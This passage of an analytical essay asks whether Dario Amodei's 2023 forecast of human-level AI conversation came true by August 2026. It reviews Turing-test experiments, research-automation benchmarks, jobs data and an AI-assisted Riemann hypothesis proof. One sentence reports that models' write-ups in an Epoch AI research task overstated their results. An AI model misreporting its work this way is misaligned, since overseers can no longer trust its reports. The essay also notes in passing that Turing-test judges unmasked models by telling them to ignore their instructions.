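The commenter's charge is stronger when the forecasts of powerful AI are compared with one another, which is a fairer test. The midpoint of the November 2024 forecast, "2026 or 2027", is the start of 2027. In February 2026, the midpoint of "one to two years" was August 2027, and that of "one to three" was February 2028. The midpoint had therefore moved back by between seven and fourteen months over fifteen months, which is close to the pattern the commenter complained of.

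The outer limit of Amodei's forecast also moved later. In February 2025 he was almost certain that the country of geniuses would exist by 2030. A year later he put the chance of it existing within ten years, by 2036, at 90%. He may not have become less confident, though, because he presented this as the weaker of two claims and also told Patel that he had "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years.

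The shift in the central date is also a rough measurement, because Amodei gave his ranges in conversation and did not present them as averages. In February 2026 he still described "2026, maybe 2027" as his hunch, and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. A slip of about a year is within that margin. But a forecast with a two-year margin, restated every few months, can slip for a long time before it is clearly wrong. Musk's promises were easier to check because each one covered only about a year.

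Others in the forum discussion argued that the heads of AI companies need investors, so their forecasts deserve as little trust as a cryptocurrency executive's forecasts for cryptocurrency. One commenter replied that anyone who wanted to know how fast cars would be in five years might reasonably ask the car industry. Carmakers know what they are building, but a further comment pointed out that they also have reasons to exaggerate it.

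Amodei's spending is some evidence of what he believed. If he were sure of the date and of the money that would follow, Anthropic would profit from buying as much computing power as it could. In February 2026 he said he would not do this, because being wrong by one year could bankrupt the company. He was mainly worried that revenue would lag behind the technology, but Ma reports that he also asked what would happen if the "country of geniuses" came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

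## Whether the forecast had come true by August 2026

In February 2026, halfway through the forecast window, Patel told Amodei, "You were right." He was judging his own stricter version of the forecast, that a model would be hard to tell from a person.

Patel was also "unsatisfied". He had privately expected a system this good at conversation to automate large parts of white-collar work, but it had not.

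In his notes on the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected Patel's wording but accepted most of the substance. He thought it was very easy to tell a model from a person, but wrote that on most topics an hour's conversation with a model was at least as good for him as one with a well-educated human.

Patel and Mowshowitz were applying different tests, which match the two readings of the forecast that Mowshowitz had distinguished in 2023:

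- **Imitation:** a judge who is trying to unmask the model cannot do so within an hour.
- **Substance:** an hour's conversation with the model is as good as one with an educated person, even if the user knows it is a machine.

Amodei's original words are closer to the test of substance, since he didn't mention a judge or a disguise.

### Whether a judge could unmask the model

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best evidence on imitation. A judge texted a person and a model at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. Judges who cannot tell the difference will pick the model half the time. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as the judge and as the person being judged. Each round lasted up to five minutes and typically had eight messages.

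In some games the researchers gave the model a persona, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In others they told it little more than that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot a weak opponent. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 online workers. This is how often judges picked the machine as the human:

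| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen first released the five-minute results in March 2025, before the forecast window opened. The 15-minute test falls inside the window because it used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

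When GPT-4.5 played a persona, judges took it for human more often than they did the real people. But the persona was a slangy teenager, far from a generally well-educated adult, and seeming educated may even have been a handicap. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games, and they were especially accurate when they took a lack of knowledge as a sign of being human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would. He suggested that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since AI already answers many questions better than people do.

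The fifteen-minute test was also much shorter than an hour. Judges and witnesses exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation. At the interface's limit of 300 characters per message, that is about 1,100 words at most, compared with about 9,000 in an hour of speech. The extra time may have helped judges a little. Online workers picked Llama 65% of the time after five minutes and 56% after fifteen, which was still no better than chance. (The five-minute figures in the table also include students.) Skilled judges might do better. The most accurate judges in the five-minute games typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few people did either. Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work.

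Short tests were never very demanding. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a model, and recognised the model only 60% of the time. Amodei thought that year that models were still some years from the conversation threshold. The usual five-minute limit comes from Turing's prediction about computers around 2000, and he did not make it part of the test.

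The recent experiment with the longest sessions took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected the model to fail because it had probably seen far less Finnish than English, and little colloquial Finnish. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

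The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant had to answer someone else's questions while acting as a judge, and the median judge asked only five questions. The sample was so small that the result is compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time.

The Finnish test weakens one objection to the American results, that the model's success owed much to the persona the researchers wrote. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the participants' description of the experiment and let it write its own role instructions. Many judges wrongly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Those who probed for known limits of language models did better. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not discuss fear or the discipline of training convincingly.

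Speech was harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?*, a February 2026 test of spoken dialogue, human judges correctly told people from machines about 73% of the time. Amodei spoke of someone who "talks" to the model, but in 2023 people mostly talked to chatbots by typing, so the models' failure in speech counts only slightly against his forecast.

A much harder test has been designed to settle a bet. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that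 of at least two of the people.

No session under these rules appears to have taken place by August 2026. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on the website Metaculus about the bet. In October 2025 they gave the computer an 85% chance of passing in time. On a related question, about a long test with informed and adversarial judges, their median date was May 2029. They evidently thought that models were still years from this level when the forecast window opened.

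Hour-long tests may have been lacking partly because researchers had lost interest in imitation. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from an AI research centre at Cambridge, notes that the field largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, and presents a *Science* article arguing against judging AI by whether it can imitate or match a human. By August 2026, nobody had shown that a model could pass as human for an hour with a determined judge, and Mowshowitz's experience suggests that it could not.

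### Whether the conversation was as good

No published experiment seems to compare talking with a model for an hour to talking with an educated person for the same time, so the evidence on substance comes from exam results and the opinions of heavy users.

In knowledge and reasoning, the models were well past the level Amodei described. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day before the forecast window opened and reported that it scored above 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which specialists with doctorates had averaged about 70%. A generally educated person would get few of these right without guessing. But high scores alone can't settle whether the forecast had come true, because exam results had also looked impressive in 2023, when Patel and Amodei agreed that the models fell short of human level.

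Users' impressions of the models changed. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that another podcast host had called the models "kind of mid" and said they deserved a B or a B minus, and he predicted that scaling would change this. By February 2026 he was saying that the models had progressed from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. Amodei has an obvious interest in describing them this way. Patel has less of an interest and complained about the models' usefulness in the same conversation, so his agreement is stronger evidence. Mowshowitz's agreement is also some evidence, since he had thought the 2023 models were not within the human range at all.

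Models still sometimes stated false things fluently, and they had no experience of their own, as the rock climbers noticed. Amodei had said "across the board", whereas Mowshowitz said "most topics", so on a strict reading the forecast had not quite come true. But no educated person is a good conversation partner on every subject either.

An hour-long conversation also suits a language model. By 2026 some models could take in about a million tokens (the pieces into which they split text) at once. An hour's talk is roughly 9,000 words, which fill only a percent or two of that space, so the model can draw on the whole conversation. Learning a job over six months is harder for a model, and this was the main reason for Patel's dissatisfaction.

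By February 2026, about two and a half years after Amodei spoke, talking to a model was very probably as good as talking to an educated person. Models may have reached that level earlier, but nobody recorded when.

### Research

Amodei had said that a model at the conversation threshold might not be able to take over most AI research. Such a model could not do so in February 2026, when he told Patel that models used for coding were speeding up the work by perhaps 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. He expected the figure to keep rising, subject to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. For example, if coding took a quarter of a project's time and a model made it instant, the whole project would go only a third faster.

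Before Amodei gave this estimate, Patel had questioned whether such gains were real. He cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. This is a weak reply, because the developers in the study didn't want to fool themselves either. Mowshowitz thought the true gain was much higher than 20%, and pointed out that such a low estimate went against Amodei's interests.

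Research requires judgement about what to try as well as coding. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, available by August 2026, tests this judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In each pair, the model must choose the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort, which is no better than chance.

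Two studies from October 2026, after the window had closed, support different answers. In *TasteVal*, which is unrelated to TASTE, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. They found that models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If so, models matched the best expert attempts around the middle of 2026, near the end of the window.

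Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes a harder task. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on the models' experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

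The results are compatible if choosing efficient experiments within a defined task is easier than coming up with a new method. Taking over most AI research would require both. Fable 5 already existed in August 2026, so its failure is evidence about the forecast period even though Epoch published the result later. By then, models had become strong research assistants, and better than that in some tasks, but they had not taken over most AI research.

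### Work

Patel based his complaint about white-collar work on years of trying to build AI tools for his podcast. He still hired people for tasks that involved only reading and writing text. He said a model might do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he had no way to help it improve as he would a new employee. His video editors spent months learning his tastes and his audience's.

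Amodei thought the more immediate obstacle was operating a computer reliably. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. He also said that coding models didn't need months on the job because they could read the whole codebase at once. Patel replied that coding was a special case because few other jobs have such a complete written record of what a worker needs to know.

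They also disagreed about why the economy had changed so little. Amodei again blamed the time companies need to adopt anything new. Patel called this "cope". He argued that an AI ought to be easier to take on than a person, because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already worked well. Yet employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, so he concluded that the models must lack some ability that workers have.

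Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. He predicted that even if AI development stopped at once, people would automate most of the tasks in digital office work within ten years, using only the models they already had. If he is right, much of the delay comes from adoption, whereas Patel's view implies that most office jobs would remain after such a pause. They could both be partly right, since Mowshowitz was talking about tasks and Patel about whole jobs.

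Employment figures do not settle whether the forecast came true. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, who produced the figures, said the gap came from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

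AI can hardly explain the start of the decline. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old, and Amodei said that summer that customers were getting much less from the models than they could have. AI may explain more of the later decline. Even if it caused the whole shortfall, 1.5 million missing jobs would be a serious change in the labour market but far short of the automation of large parts of white-collar work.

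### Mathematics

Progress in mathematics was much faster. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that a model can be very good at coding and yet "can't quite prove the prime number theorem". That theorem, proved in 1896, states that the number of primes up to a large number x is approximately x/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would make this kind of estimate far more precise, limiting the error in a refined version of the formula to roughly the square root of x.

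On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude did most of the work near the end. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In the 2023 interview Amodei had given the hypothesis as his example of something people hope to solve "someday".

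The proof came more than three months after the window closed, and it is weak evidence of whether a model can hold an educated conversation. It is more relevant to Amodei's remark that models enter the human range at different points for different tasks. In 2026 models went from the level of good students to solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while Patel was still paying people to choose his clips. In February Amodei was most confident about tasks whose results can be checked, which partly explains the difference, because a proof is easier to check than an editor's taste.

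### Whether a safety slowdown occurred

The deliberate slowdown that Amodei had named as the main obstacle does not seem to have held the field back before August 2026. In February, Patel observed that the leading labs were overtaking one another every few months. Amodei said that Anthropic did more safety work than its competitors and that this added to the pressure on it, but he also said the company was doing everything it could to grow revenue 20- or 30-fold a year instead of 10-fold. OpenAI's pre-training loss also began to fall much faster in February.

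Companies discussed limiting the pace of development, but Pachocki's proposal for shared standards and Kaplan's reply came in November and December 2026. The models people were talking to in early 2026 therefore came from roughly the unrestrained race Amodei had assumed.
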